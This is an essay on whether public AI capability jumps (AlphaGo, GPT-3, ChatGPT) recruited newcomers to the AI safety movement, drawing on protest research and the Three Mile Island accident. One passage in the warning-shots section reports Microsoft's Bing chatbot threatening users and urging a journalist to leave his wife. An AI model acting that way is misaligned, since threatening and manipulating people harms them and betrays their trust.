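# Did AlphaGo, GPT-3 and ChatGPT Recruit Strangers to AI Safety? Moral Shocks and Suddenly Imposed Grievances

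## How movements gain members, and the three AI events in question

Most research on protest finds that people join social movements through people they already know. Researchers in the same field have proposed two ideas to explain the exceptions. James Jasper's "moral shock" is an unexpected event or piece of information that outrages a person enough that they become inclined to take political action, whether or not they know anyone in a movement. Edward Walsh's "suddenly imposed grievance" is a wrong or threat forced on a population by an abrupt event, such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

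The AI safety movement consists of people trying to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes a research and policy field and a smaller set of public campaign groups. Its main concern is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The movement has grown considerably since 2016, and over the same years AI several times publicly did things that most onlookers thought were still far off. The best-known cases are AlphaGo's victory at the board game Go in March 2016, the language model GPT-3 in mid-2020 and the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. For at least part of its audience, each was a capability jump, meaning a publicly visible advance in what AI can do that exceeds what its audience expected.

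Did these events bring in strangers, meaning recruits who knew nobody in the movement and belonged to none of its groups before they became concerned? Nobody appears to have tested Jasper's or Walsh's idea directly on people who joined AI safety. The evidence is indirect, and it can only be understood alongside what sociologists know about how people join movements in ordinary times.

### Many sympathizers, few participants

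In the early 1980s NATO planned to station American cruise missiles in the Netherlands. Klandermans and Oegema, both at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, studied the campaign against the missiles to learn how agreement turns into action, and published their results in 1987. According to *Micromobilization*, a teaching chapter on how individuals become activists, 74 percent of the people they sampled opposed the missiles and 4 percent took part in a large demonstration, or about one opponent in eighteen.

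To get from the larger group to the smaller one, a person had to sympathize with the movement, be reached by an appeal, want to go, and not be prevented by something such as illness or work. Sociologists use the term "mobilization" for the whole process of going from agreeing with a cause to giving it time, money or work. To want to go, people had to dislike the missiles, know others who were going, and believe that the march would do some good, if only by pushing the Dutch government to work against the nuclear arms race. Friends, relatives and neighbours had more influence on whether people wanted to go than approaches from peace organizations did.

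In a later study of a petition against the same missiles, the two researchers found that 18.2 percent of those who meant to sign had changed their minds some months later. Of the rest, 14.8 percent still did not sign. In total, about three in ten people who had intended to sign never did, though signing took very little effort. Weak commitment was part of the reason in both groups. The people who changed their minds also lacked support from those around them, and the people who meant to sign but didn't had little contact with anyone who had signed.

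The same is true beyond the Dutch missile case. Klandermans (2015) points out in *Collective Action* that even mass mobilization seldom involves more than a few percent of a population. Across 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010, a steady 6 to 7 percent of people said they had joined a lawful demonstration in the past year.

With recruitment rates this low, a poll in which most people call AI dangerous is weak evidence that anybody joined the movement. But recruiting even a tiny fraction of a large audience can transform a movement that starts very small. If a capability jump reaches a hundred million people and recruits one in ten thousand, that is ten thousand recruits, many times the number of people working on AI safety in 2016.

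### Why acquaintance matters so much

The sociologists David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson published the classic version of the network explanation in 1980. They argued that many people have attitudes that suit a movement, but whether they join depends largely on whether they have ties to someone already in it. Network recruitment means joining through friends, family, colleagues or groups one already belongs to.

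Social ties draw people into movements partly through social pressure. People tend to agree to requests from someone they know because they value the relationship, according to Walgrave and Wouters (2014) in *The missing link in the diffusion of protest*. Ties also matter before and after the request, and Passy distinguishes three of their functions in *Socialization, Connection, and the Structure/Agency Gap*. Networks socialize people, giving them the values and political awareness that make an issue feel like theirs. They connect willing people to opportunities to take part, such as a meeting or an organization. They also shape the decision to take part, because people judge the risks, the odds of success and the likely turnout partly by watching others.

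A shock could plausibly replace the socializing. Someone who has never met an activist can read the news and conclude that AI is dangerous. They seem much less likely to learn where to go, or decide that going is worthwhile, from the news alone. So a recruit might become concerned because of an event but join because of a friend. *The Mobilization Dropout Race* (Van Laer, 2017) offers some support for separating these stages. It used data on 2,100 potential and actual participants in a Belgian climate demonstration and found that personal networks and motivation had distinct roles at different stages.

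People's accounts of why they joined a movement can leave out the role of social ties. *Micromobilization* summarizes interviews with 34 women activists, of whom only 8 got involved on their own initiative. Friends or acquaintances recruited 13, husbands or boyfriends 3, and other relatives 10. Many of the women still said they joined because their convictions had changed, but for most of them that change came after they had met people in the movement. AI safety researchers who say they joined because of GPT-3 may likewise have already known people in the field.

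The correlation between social ties and participation is solid, but its cause is less clear, since worried people may also seek out worried friends. Tindall, Stoddart and colleagues, in *On Movements*, still list the balance between influence and selection among the open questions. One study partly addresses this problem. van Stekelenburg, Anikina and colleagues (2013), in *From Correlation to Causation*, surveyed people within about a month of their moving into a newly built Dutch neighbourhood, and again two months later. Between the surveys, the city allowed a mosque to hold services in a community building, and residents protested. The researchers therefore had measurements from before the dispute, in a place where local ties had barely formed. This is close to a direct test of Walsh's situation, in which an abrupt decision affects everyone in one place. Even there, residents with larger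 social networks were more likely to protest.

There are exceptions, though. In the sociologist Kristin Luker's study of American abortion politics, pro-life activists had more often sought out the movement on their own, while most pro-choice activists had been recruited by others. Mass media also reach people whom organizations miss. *Mobilizing Usual versus Unusual Protesters* (Walgrave, Wouters and Ketelaars, 2022) analysed surveys of 8,005 people at 71 demonstrations in nine European countries. Only 733 (9.1 percent) had never protested before. The estimated chance of being a first-timer was 7 percent for people who had heard about the event through an organization and 12 percent for those who had heard through the media.

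That gap is modest, and first-time protesters are at best a rough stand-in for strangers, since they may well have friends in the movement. The surveys also cover only people who turned up. When newspapers had covered a demonstration heavily beforehand, more of the participants came because a partner, relative or friend had asked them to. Publicity and personal ties may therefore work together, with the news giving people a reason to ask each other.

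### Discontent is cheap, organization is not

The network finding fits a broader theory about where movements come from. Until the 1970s most American sociologists assumed that movements grow when grievances grow. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, proposed assuming instead that there is "always enough discontent in any society" to supply a movement with supporters, if the movement is effectively organized and has the backing of some established elite. On this view, money, labour and the organizations to gather them are scarce, while grievances are sometimes secondary and can even be created by activists and organizations.

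Their example is Medicare, the American health insurance programme for the elderly. Older people no doubt needed money for medical care, but they formed groups to lobby for the programme only after the legislation was before Congress. A lobbying group set up by the AFL-CIO, a trade union federation, did the organizing.

McCarthy and Zald also adopt a puzzle from the economist Mancur Olson. When a movement wins something that everyone enjoys, such as clean air, each person gains whether or not they helped, so few will take on the burden alone. Lower existential risk is an especially clear example. By Olson's reasoning, a frightened stranger should stay at home and hope that others deal with it, unless something makes taking part easy or rewarding, such as a salary or a circle of friends who care about the same thing.

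Jasper and Walsh can accept all of this. They claim that some events change how much discontent there is, and do so quickly enough that people start looking for a movement before anyone in it has contacted them.

### AI safety before 2016

Just before AlphaGo's match, AI safety looked like a field that people joined through others they knew, as network theories of recruitment predict. The overview in *Timeline of AI safety* names nine organizations founded by the end of 2015, several of them tiny. The oldest, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), was started in 2000 by the self-taught researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford followed in 2005. People met on the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky's posts became the basis of the forum LessWrong, and later through effective altruism,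 a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Until about 2012 the field overlapped heavily with transhumanism, the hope of using technology to surpass human biological limits. The investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn were among the field's main funders. With so few employers and donors, it must have been hard to do paid work on AI safety without getting to know the others who did.

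Two features of this early period make the later evidence harder to interpret. First, the field put its arguments on the open web, so a teenager with no contacts could find LessWrong and become convinced. Strangers were presumably arriving all along, so finding some of them after ChatGPT proves little unless their share went up. Second, the subject was already spreading before any of the three events. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk were voicing concern in public. The next year there was an open letter on AI, a conference in Puerto Rico and a long discussion on the popular blog Wait But Why, and OpenAI was founded. Any growth after March 2016 may simply continue this earlier trend.

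### What the systems could do, and who saw it

AlphaGo, a program from the London company Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. It could play only Go. Millions of people watched the games live, especially in East Asia, but the public could not try the program. Many specialists had thought a win over a top professional was about ten years away. DeepMind had given some warning in January by announcing that AlphaGo had defeated the European champion, Fan Hui, but Lee still expected to win easily.

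GPT-3 had a far smaller audience. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in late May 2020 and began admitting outside users from a waiting list in June. Most of those who tried the model were developers and researchers, while others saw samples on social media. GPT-3 continued whatever text a user gave it. With a few examples in the prompt, it could also translate, answer questions or write simple code without further training. It was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, its 2019 predecessor. OpenAI researchers had published evidence in January 2020 that such models improve predictably with size, so GPT-3 was less surprising to people who had read that work and taken it seriously.

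ChatGPT's main novelty was access. OpenAI released it on the web on 30 November 2022, free to anyone with an account in the countries it served, and a million people signed up within five days. It could answer questions, draft essays, and write and correct code in ordinary conversation. The underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, was not much better than what developers could already use, so specialists had less reason to be surprised than the public, most of whom had never knowingly used a language model. OpenAI had called the release a research preview and did not foresee the response.

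OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 to paying ChatGPT subscribers and to developers on a waiting list. It reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom tenth. People had been expecting a successor for months, though perhaps not one that much better. GPT-4 came so soon after ChatGPT that their effects are hard to separate, so it makes sense to treat the two releases as one episode with two dates.

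### Four predictions and a rival

If capability jumps recruit people in the way Jasper and Walsh describe, four things should show up in the record:

1. Joining rises soon after the event, by more than the existing trend would produce.
2. Many of the joiners are strangers, and they make up a larger share than before.
3. Joiners report outrage, or fear joined to blame, where blame is the judgement that identifiable people caused the threat and could have acted otherwise. Amazement or professional curiosity would not count.
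4. Places equally exposed to the event respond alike, whether or not they already had an AI safety group.

On the network account, by contrast, existing members should respond to a capability jump by giving more talks, starting more courses and urging their friends to join with more confidence. New members should then come through existing ties and cluster in the universities, companies and cities where the movement already had people. Klandermans notes that organizers recruit first among people they know, and that this is often enough.

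Both accounts allow for a jump in numbers, so the first prediction cannot distinguish between them. The share of strangers and the location of growth are better evidence. Speed also needs careful interpretation, because a person can join a protest within a week but may need years to retrain as a researcher. Campaign groups should therefore grow sooner than the research field under either account.

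Another difficulty is that people misremember when they joined. Passy cites a test in which trade unionists gave the year they had joined in two separate interviews. Only 46 percent gave the same year both times, and another 25 percent gave years that were one apart. An error of one year can make someone who joined before ChatGPT's release appear to have joined after it.

McCarthy and Zald would look first at money. In 2016, the year of AlphaGo's match, the foundation Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area and began to increase its grants considerably, so growth in the following years could be due as much to the grants as to the match. The effects of money and public attention are easier to separate in late 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November, ending the FTX Future Fund, which had begun funding AI safety earlier in the year, and ChatGPT drew the public's attention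 to AI the same month.

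## What a moral shock is, and whether a capability jump is one

James Jasper set out the idea of moral shock at length in his 1997 book *The Art of Moral Protest*, and he has hardly changed the definition since. Goodwin and Jasper (2006), in *Emotions and Social Movements*, repeat it in their survey of research on emotion in protest. It combines four conditions:

1. An unexpected event happens, or a person comes across an unexpected piece of information. A report on slaughterhouses can therefore shock someone even though the slaughterhouses were there all along.
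2. The event or information offends the person's sense of right and wrong.
3. The person feels outrage. Goodwin and Jasper describe the jolt as physical, like vertigo or nausea.
4. The person becomes inclined to take political action.

An inclination is still well short of joining, as the Dutch missile campaign showed.

Blame is missing from this list, but Jasper's account depends on it. Goodwin and Jasper explain that sudden changes in people's surroundings can arouse both dread, which can paralyse them, and anger, which can become the basis of mobilization. Anger needs a target, so activists work hard to suggest one. But blame doesn't have to come first. In experiments by the sociologist William Gamson and his collaborators, ordinary people who witnessed misconduct by authority figures became hostile before they had worked out what was unjust about it. Gamson also warned that organizers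 looking for a concrete target may exaggerate what individuals did and overlook the structures behind a problem. It is easy to imagine this happening with AI, since it is simpler to be angry at a chief executive than at competition between companies and countries.

The best-known cases of moral shock have an obvious culprit. Kristin Luker found that the US Supreme Court's 1973 decision in Roe v. Wade shocked certain women, mainly Catholic housewives, into lives of activism against abortion. In the 1980s many American churchgoers became activists after learning that the CIA had sponsored the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. Sharon Nepstad and Christian Smith, who studied them, stress that many already had personal connections with Central Americans, through returning missionaries and through refugees their congregations sheltered. These ties, which were to the victims and not necessarily to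 activists, made the news matter more to them.

A shock can also change people who are already involved. Deborah Gould studied gay and lesbian activism during the AIDS epidemic. In 1986, about five years into the epidemic, the Supreme Court upheld a state law against sodomy in Bowers v. Hardwick. Indignation at the ruling, and at the government's inaction on AIDS, helped turn a community that had favoured volunteering and quiet lobbying toward militant groups such as ACT UP. A capability jump could likewise push an AI safety researcher into public campaigning, which would add a member to a campaign group without bringing anyone new into the movement.

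Defining moral shocks by their effects risks circular reasoning. If an event counts as a moral shock only when it makes people want to act, anyone who finds protesters after an event can call it a shock, but the label doesn't explain why they protested. El Kurd, in *Transnational Moral shocks*, a conference paper on Palestinian activism, observes that scholars have often used the concept to explain protests after the fact, and questions what counts as a moral shock. Researchers studying AI can avoid this problem by asking what moral rule each capability jump broke, and whom people could blame for it, before counting who joined afterwards.

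### Strangers in one movement, friends in another

Jasper and the sociologist Jane Poulsen published the founding study, "Recruiting Strangers and Friends", in 1995. They surveyed and interviewed animal rights and anti-nuclear protesters about what had drawn them in. Animal rights protesters tended to cite things they had read or seen, while anti-nuclear protesters more often cited friends, family and earlier activism.

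Jasper and Poulsen showed that shocks can recruit strangers, but also that a movement can recruit mostly through existing social ties. Their anti-nuclear result gives reason to doubt that capability jumps will bring large numbers of strangers into AI safety. Nuclear power resembles advanced AI in that its opponents largely fear a future catastrophe. It had also already produced a frightening accident at Three Mile Island, yet its protesters still came mainly through people they knew.

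The anti-nuclear movement could draw on many ties from years of earlier protest. AI safety in 2016 had few members who could ask others to join, which makes it look more like animal rights. Wrenn (2023) notes in *Shocked or Satiated?* that the animal rights movement has had less success with personal networks than the civil rights movement, which could call on churches, families and classmates.

A later survey puts numbers on the animal rights side. Lowe and Ginsberg (2002), in *Animal Rights as a Post-Citizenship Movement*, questioned 105 people at a large animal rights conference in Virginia in 2000. This is how they said they had come to the movement:

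| Route into animal rights | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Gradually, through things they read or saw | 58% |
| Sudden conversion | 26% |
| Influence of friends or family later in life | 9% |
| Raised that way by family | 4% |

The sudden converts usually credited publications or direct experiences with animals. Even in the movement with the best evidence for moral shocks, slow persuasion was more than twice as common as sudden conversion. Many of the people who were persuaded slowly were probably strangers too. A rise in the share of strangers in AI safety after ChatGPT would count against the network account, but it wouldn't show that anyone had felt a moral shock, because people may just have had more to read about AI.

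These self-reports have several limitations. Half of the respondents had been in the movement for more than ten years, so they were recalling events from long ago. Respondents also gave different answers about themselves and about others. Only 35 percent said friends had influenced their own first step, and 17 percent said family had. When asked what works on other people, 83 percent named friends and 71 percent named family. Perhaps these activists were unusual, or perhaps they left friends out of their own stories, as many of the women activists in *Micromobilization* seem to have done. This survey, too, covered only people who had joined.

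### Shocks that campaigners make

Animal rights campaigners made many of their movement's moral shocks themselves, though the term suggests an event that simply happens, such as a court ruling. Wrenn traces the practice back to early nineteenth-century Britain, where the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals filled its materials with graphic descriptions and engravings of suffering. Ruth Harrison's *Animal Machines* (1964) did the same for factory farming. Activists today stand silently in busy streets, often masked, and play slaughterhouse footage to passers-by on laptops. Lowe and Ginsberg's sudden converts mentioned John Robbins's book *Diet for a New America* and leaflets from the campaign group PETA.

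Jasper and Poulsen call the most effective of these materials "condensing symbols", meaning images or phrases that let people grasp a whole moral argument at once. A photograph of a monkey strapped down in a laboratory shows a suffering victim and implies that someone strapped it there, so it can anger viewers without any explanation of the ethics.

Wrenn's own story shows how an accidental shock and a campaigner's shock can work together. Wrenn (2013), writing in *A Month of Vegan Research* about Jasper and Poulsen's study, recalls growing up in rural Appalachia without knowing any vegans. At 13 she was watching a cooking programme with her mother when the host visited a butcher's shop with pigs' heads hanging from the ceiling. She immediately became a vegetarian. She then wrote to PETA, which replied with leaflets that were even more shocking, and she resolved to become vegan as soon as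 she left home.

None of the three AI events came with a picture of this kind. Viewers of AlphaGo saw black and white stones on a board. GPT-3 and ChatGPT produced text on a screen, much of it helpful and polite. Sympathizers have had to invent the images. In late December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, a Twitter user posted a drawing of a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing a smiley-face mask. The drawing suggests that a chatbot's friendliness is a thin cover over something alien. It became popular among people who work on AI, but it is a poor condensing symbol because outsiders usually need someone to explain it.

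### Shock without surprise

Stockdale's *Moral Shock* (2022) argues that a shock need not be unexpected, contrary to the common view among philosophers that shock is just intense surprise. It starts with an incident in her own classroom. A male student who had made inappropriate comments all semester raised his hand and asked when she planned to have children. She had expected more such remarks from him, but the question still shocked her. She blushed, struggled to speak, and managed only to call the question inappropriate and move on. She began to feel angry after class, while telling her partner about it.

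Stockdale describes being in shock as finding an event intensely bewildering because it disrupts one's sense of what the world should be like and how people should behave. She attributes shock to a lack of emotional preparation. She imagines two people, John and Mia, who are equally sure that Donald Trump will soon post another offensive tweet. When he does, it shocks John but not Mia, who has grown numb. Since both expected the tweet, expectation can't explain why only John is shocked.

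A defender of the surprise view could answer that John expected an offensive tweet but not that particular one. Stockdale replies that events often have details nobody foresaw without being shocking. When a good speaker gives a good talk, the audience won't have predicted exactly what would be good about it, but they will be impressed, not shocked. This reply doesn't quite settle the matter, because someone can believe that a thing will happen without having taken it in, and "emotionally unprepared" may be another name for that state.

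If Stockdale is right, people who had predicted a capability could still feel shock when it arrived. A researcher might have believed for years, from published trends, that a program would soon write passable essays, and still feel stunned on watching it write one. Some of those most shaken by GPT-3 or ChatGPT would then already have followed AI closely, and some of them would already have had friends in the movement. But Jasper's condition that the event be unexpected suggests looking first at outsiders.

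Stockdale also doubts that shock leads straight to action. She suggests that it can delay anger, bring on shame, and make it hard to do anything at all. She offers these as hypotheses, supported by examples rather than experiments. Most of her examples last seconds or minutes, whereas Jasper wants to explain what people do over weeks and months. In a 2011 review, translated into Spanish as *Las emociones y los movimientos sociales* (2012), Jasper classes shock among the reflex emotions, which usually appear and subside quickly. Moral emotions such as indignation last longer, because they rest on a person's principles. The two accounts are therefore compatible up to a point. A person could freeze on the evening they first try ChatGPT and be indignant a week later, or the shock could wear off without indignation ever following.

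She also suggests that shocking events tend to take a prominent place in the stories people tell about their moral lives, because they are easy to remember and often retold. So a recruit who joined AI safety in 2023 after years of reading and several conversations with friends may sincerely name ChatGPT as the reason, because they remember its release best.

### Why shocks misfire or wear off

Wrenn (2013), in *Resonance of Moral Shocks in Abolitionist Animal Rights Advocacy*, reviewed the research on shock tactics and concluded that they can help recruitment, but that their success depends on people's existing frameworks, ideology and identity. She focuses on "abolitionists", who want to end all use of animals. Most people in Western countries already think that farmers should treat animals humanely. After seeing slaughterhouse footage, someone who believes this may decide to buy meat from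 better-treated animals instead of giving up meat, as the campaigner wanted.

This could happen with AI. A person alarmed by ChatGPT might conclude that careful companies should build advanced AI before careless ones do, or that they should learn to use AI before they lose their job to it. Neither conclusion leads to campaigning for a pause. The first could well lead to a safety job at one of the careful companies, which some in the movement would count as a success and others as a failure.

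Repeated shocks are another problem. For *Shocked or Satiated?*, Wrenn interviewed 25 animal rights activists by email to find out whether shocking images keep activists motivated after they join. Only two said they looked at such images to stay motivated, both among the youngest in the group, and eleven avoided them outright. Fifteen mentioned some kind of psychological distress, and nine used a variant of the word "trauma". "It makes me feel helpless and overwhelmed and too sad to act," one wrote. Twelve used the images to win over the public, half of them with reservations, while six of those who did not were worried about driving people away.

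The sample was small, and most of the activists probably came through Wrenn's own Twitter account, so many would have known her work. Interviews with committed activists can't show how shocks affect strangers. But these interviews do suggest that what brings a person into activism may later wear them out. Wrenn also wonders whether information overload has made the public harder to shock than it was in 1995.

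*The moral significance of shock*, a philosophical chapter, gives a reason to expect this kind of fading. It argues that shock at a wrong expresses commitment to a moral norm, and that if people keep failing to act on the norm, the commitment weakens and the shock gradually disappears. Stockdale's Mia went numb in much the same way. If the same is true of AI, each capability jump that people watch without acting makes the next one less likely to move them. That would be a reason to doubt that every new system will recruit more people than the last, but neither the chapter nor Stockdale tested the idea on AI.

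A shock can also change relations between organizations. *Moral Shocks and (De)mobilization* (El Kurd, Abrahams and Almasri, 2025) studies this neglected effect in the Palestinian movement during and after the 2021 protests known as the Unity Intifada. It focuses particularly on outbidding, in which rival groups compete for supporters by taking ever stronger positions. Outbidding can keep supporters active, but it can also split a movement and drive moderates away. AI safety could split along an obvious line, between people who want to halt the development of advanced AI and people who work on safety inside the companies developing it. A capability jump might therefore bring in new members while making it harder for old ones to work together.

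### AlphaGo, GPT-3 and ChatGPT, condition by condition

The table below applies Jasper's conditions, plus blame, to the three events as they would have appeared to an onlooker who had heard no arguments about existential risk. The entries are rough judgements about what people could react to in each event.

| Condition | AlphaGo (2016) | GPT-3 (2020) | ChatGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected | Yes, for Go players and many specialists | Yes, for most developers who tried it; less so for those who had followed the scaling research | Yes, for the public; less so for specialists |
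| Breaks a moral rule | No | In part: prejudiced text, possible misuse | In part: cheating, false answers, use of writers' work |
| Someone to blame | DeepMind, but only for winning | OpenAI | OpenAI, and soon Microsoft and Google |
| Outrage | Unlikely | Limited, and mostly about bias | Some, mostly about jobs, schools and copyright |
| Inclination to act on existential risk | Only with a further argument | Only with a further argument | Only with a further argument |

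The only condition AlphaGo clearly meets is unexpectedness. Lee Sedol had agreed to play, the match was fair, and nobody was hurt. Viewers could feel sorry for Lee, or uneasy about what machines might do next, without thinking that anyone had done wrong.

GPT-3 gave people more to object to. OpenAI's own paper reported that the model associated words such as "violent" and "terrorism" with Islam more often than with other religions. But people who objected to prejudiced software could already join the researchers and critics working on bias in AI, a cause largely separate from the movement to prevent catastrophe. A better example of a moral shock came six months later, in December 2020, when the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru said that Google had fired her in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said that it had accepted her resignation. More than two thousand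 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Unlike the release of GPT-3, the dispute involved an apparent injustice and a named employer, and people responded within days.

ChatGPT drew more complaints, and they were closer to home. Teachers worried about cheating, and writers objected that companies had trained models on their work without asking. Blame became easier in February 2023, when Microsoft and Google announced rival chatbots within a day of each other, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". That looks like a choice by someone who could have acted otherwise. Still, most of the resulting anger didn't lead people to AI safety. Many Hollywood screenwriters, for example, had a grievance about AI, but they pursued it through their union, and limits on the use of AI were among their demands when they went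 on strike that May.

Experimental work on outrage also suggests that capability jumps are poorly suited to provoking it. The psychologists Jessop, Kim and Sloman gave people scenarios that might provoke outrage and measured their emotional responses. Anger and disgust predicted the level of outrage better than surprise, a sense of threat or the severity of the moral violation did. The result for anger isn't very informative, because anger is so close to outrage. But surprise and a sense of threat, the main reactions to a capability jump, were weaker predictors.

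### From ability to danger

A defender of the moral shock explanation can reply that nobody needs to be outraged by a Go match or a chatbot. What outrages people is a conclusion that they draw from it. Spelled out, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. AI can now do something that seemed years away.
2. Much more powerful AI may therefore arrive sooner than expected.
3. People may be unable to control it, and everyone could die as a result.
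4. Particular companies are building it anyway, though their leaders know the risk.

This breaks a serious rule against gambling with other people's lives without their consent. Jasper's definition allows for this because it covers information as well as events. But a capability jump supplies only the first step and some support for the second. The idea that people could lose control of AI has to come from an argument, and the charge against the companies from facts about what their leaders know.

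A reader of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 might have found its argument convincing but set it aside as a problem for the distant future. ChatGPT could have changed that person's timelines, meaning their estimate of how soon AI will match or surpass people at most work. The argument would then have gained moral weight because the facts had changed, even though the reader's moral principles had not. Such a reader could still be a stranger to the movement. Michael Young's research, as summarized by Goodwin and Jasper, describes the opposite shift among American evangelicals in the 1830s. They had long known about slavery but treated it as a metaphor for their own sinfulness, and they became abolitionists when they began to see slavery itself as a sin, though the facts had changed little.

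People who had never heard the argument needed someone to interpret the event for them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter that accused AI companies of an "out-of-control race" and called for a six-month pause. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. For a newcomer, learning that the people building AI thought it might kill everyone fits Jasper's definition much better than ChatGPT does. The news is unexpected, concerns identifiable people, and is easy to find outrageous. It could also reassure readers, if they took the signatures as proof that responsible people were in charge.

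The reply does preserve the idea of moral shock for AI, but if the shock depends so heavily on interpretation, the credit belongs less to the technology than to the people who interpret it, many of whom are already in the movement. McCarthy and Zald would say that this is simply organizations creating grievances. Jasper can accept much of that, since he has always held that organizers use rhetoric to generate moral shocks. His account still differs from the network one in how the interpretation reaches people. A stranger can join because of an interpretation in a newspaper or podcast, but if it comes from a friend over dinner, the case counts as network recruitment, even if the chatbot helped start the conversation.

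### Can people be shocked by something they enjoy?

ChatGPT's users mostly liked it, but they could still have been morally shocked by it, because people can have several feelings about one event, each directed at a different feature of it. Stockdale even allows for pleasant moral shocks, such as hearing a racist aunt condemn racism. Jasper's narrower concept requires outrage, but a person can enjoy a product and be outraged at how a company makes it or what the company plans to build next.

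The closest comparison is again animal rights. Most people who converted to the cause had presumably enjoyed meat for years, and seeing how it was produced shocked them. ChatGPT's users saw the finished product but, unlike people who watched slaughterhouse footage, saw nothing troubling behind it.

Enjoying a product can still weaken the response to a moral shock. Lowe and Ginsberg's respondents were committed enough to attend an animal rights conference, yet a common reason for not being fully vegan was that they didn't want to give up particular products. Someone who relies on ChatGPT every working day has a similar reason not to think through an alarming idea about AI. Far fewer people had such a reason with AlphaGo or GPT-3.

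### Surprise, focusing events and warning shots

Several other terms for dramatic events overlap with moral shock, and confusing them with it makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The simplest is surprise, which involves no moral judgement. Every capability jump surprises its audience by definition, but the audience may just be impressed.

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare event that draws the attention of policymakers and the public to a problem at the same time. In Thomas Birkland's version, the event either does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm to come, so a capability jump could qualify. ChatGPT has a good claim to be one. In May 2023 the US Senate questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about regulating AI, and in November the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety. But a focusing event is defined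 by its effect on what governments pay attention to, and it can have that effect without outraging or recruiting anybody. It can also enlarge the field indirectly. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and hired researchers for it. Any count of people who started working on AI safety after ChatGPT would include some of them, even if they came because the job was interesting.

People in AI safety also talk about "warning shots", visible but limited harms that reveal the danger of much worse ones. A warning shot is a kind of incident, an event in which an AI system does harm or acts against instructions, whereas AlphaGo, GPT-3 and ChatGPT were displays of ability. Microsoft's Bing chatbot came closer to being a warning shot in February 2023, when it threatened some of its users and urged a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife, though it did no serious damage. An incident is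 more likely than a display of ability to meet Jasper's conditions, because there is a harm to be angry about and usually a company that should have prevented it. The usual model for a warning shot is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where part of the reactor core melted, little radiation escaped, and people living nearby learned how much worse it could have been.

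## Suddenly imposed grievances: nuclear accidents compared with AI releases

Early on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open in the second of two reactors at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The operators misread their gauges, and part of the core melted. Two days later, Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and small children living nearby to leave. Then officials announced that a hydrogen bubble had formed inside the reactor and might explode. The bubble never exploded and the health effects were not serious, but more than 100,000 people fled their homes, according to Missouri Western State University's *Walter Cronkite* (2016).

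A mother from York, a city south of the plant, described those days for the news site PA Post. She took her children, aged one, three and five, to relatives in Washington while her husband stayed to work. When he was about to follow, she asked him to bring only their photo albums. Later, while teaching herself about nuclear power, she joined the speakers' group of a new local organization, the Antinuclear Group Representing York, or ANGRY.

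Edward Walsh, a sociologist at Pennsylvania State University, used the term "suddenly imposed grievances" for what had happened to people living near Three Mile Island in a 1981 article, *Resource Mobilization and Citizen Protest in Communities around Three Mile Island*. *Macromobilization*, a textbook chapter on why movements emerge, also applies the term to new policies, such as the 1974 order to integrate Boston's schools by busing students between neighbourhoods. Many white residents organized against the order. A grievance in this sense is a feeling of having been wronged, whether or not an outsider would agree. The chapter adds that sudden changes can free people to act by disrupting their daily routines, and an evacuation disrupts those routines thoroughly.

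Before the accident at Three Mile Island, local opposition to the plant was weak. Roush (1994), in *Catastrophe and Control*, a history of technological disasters that draws on Walsh's research, describes Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA) as a small group that had worked out of a basement apartment in Harrisburg since 1977. Because its phone number came right after the plant's in the directory, many people trying to call the company reached TMIA instead. After the accident, thousands of people who had never acted on their doubts about nuclear power joined TMIA or one of four new groups: ANGRY, People Against Nuclear Energy, the Susquehanna Valley Alliance and the Newberry Township Steering Committee.

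This was a problem for McCarthy and Zald, who had treated discontent as constant and resources as scarce. The towns around the plant were no richer in April than in March, but their residents were more frightened and angry, and they looked for an organization to join or started one. If grievances can grow this quickly, they can help explain why a movement expands in one month and not another. But the accident also brought resources, so it doesn't isolate the effect of grievances. Reporters arrived, and residents who had dismissed anti-nuclear campaigners as a radical fringe began to take them seriously.

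Residents also had someone to blame. In a 1980 survey of people living within 25 miles of the plant, fewer than 8 percent considered its operator, Metropolitan Edison, believable or reliable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, did little better. One resident resented the NRC even more than the company, because "the feds were supposed to be in control".

They also had a decision to fight, because the plant's owner wanted to restart its other reactor, which was out of service when the accident happened. About 70 percent of local people opposed the restart throughout the six-year dispute, and in May 1982 voters in three nearby counties rejected it by two to one in a non-binding ballot. The NRC approved it anyway in May 1985. Hundreds of demonstrators blocked the gates, police arrested 82 of them, and the reactor was running again that October. Roush estimates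 that tens of thousands of people took some part in the dispute, if only by voting, and that hundreds became committed activists.

### Where a group already existed

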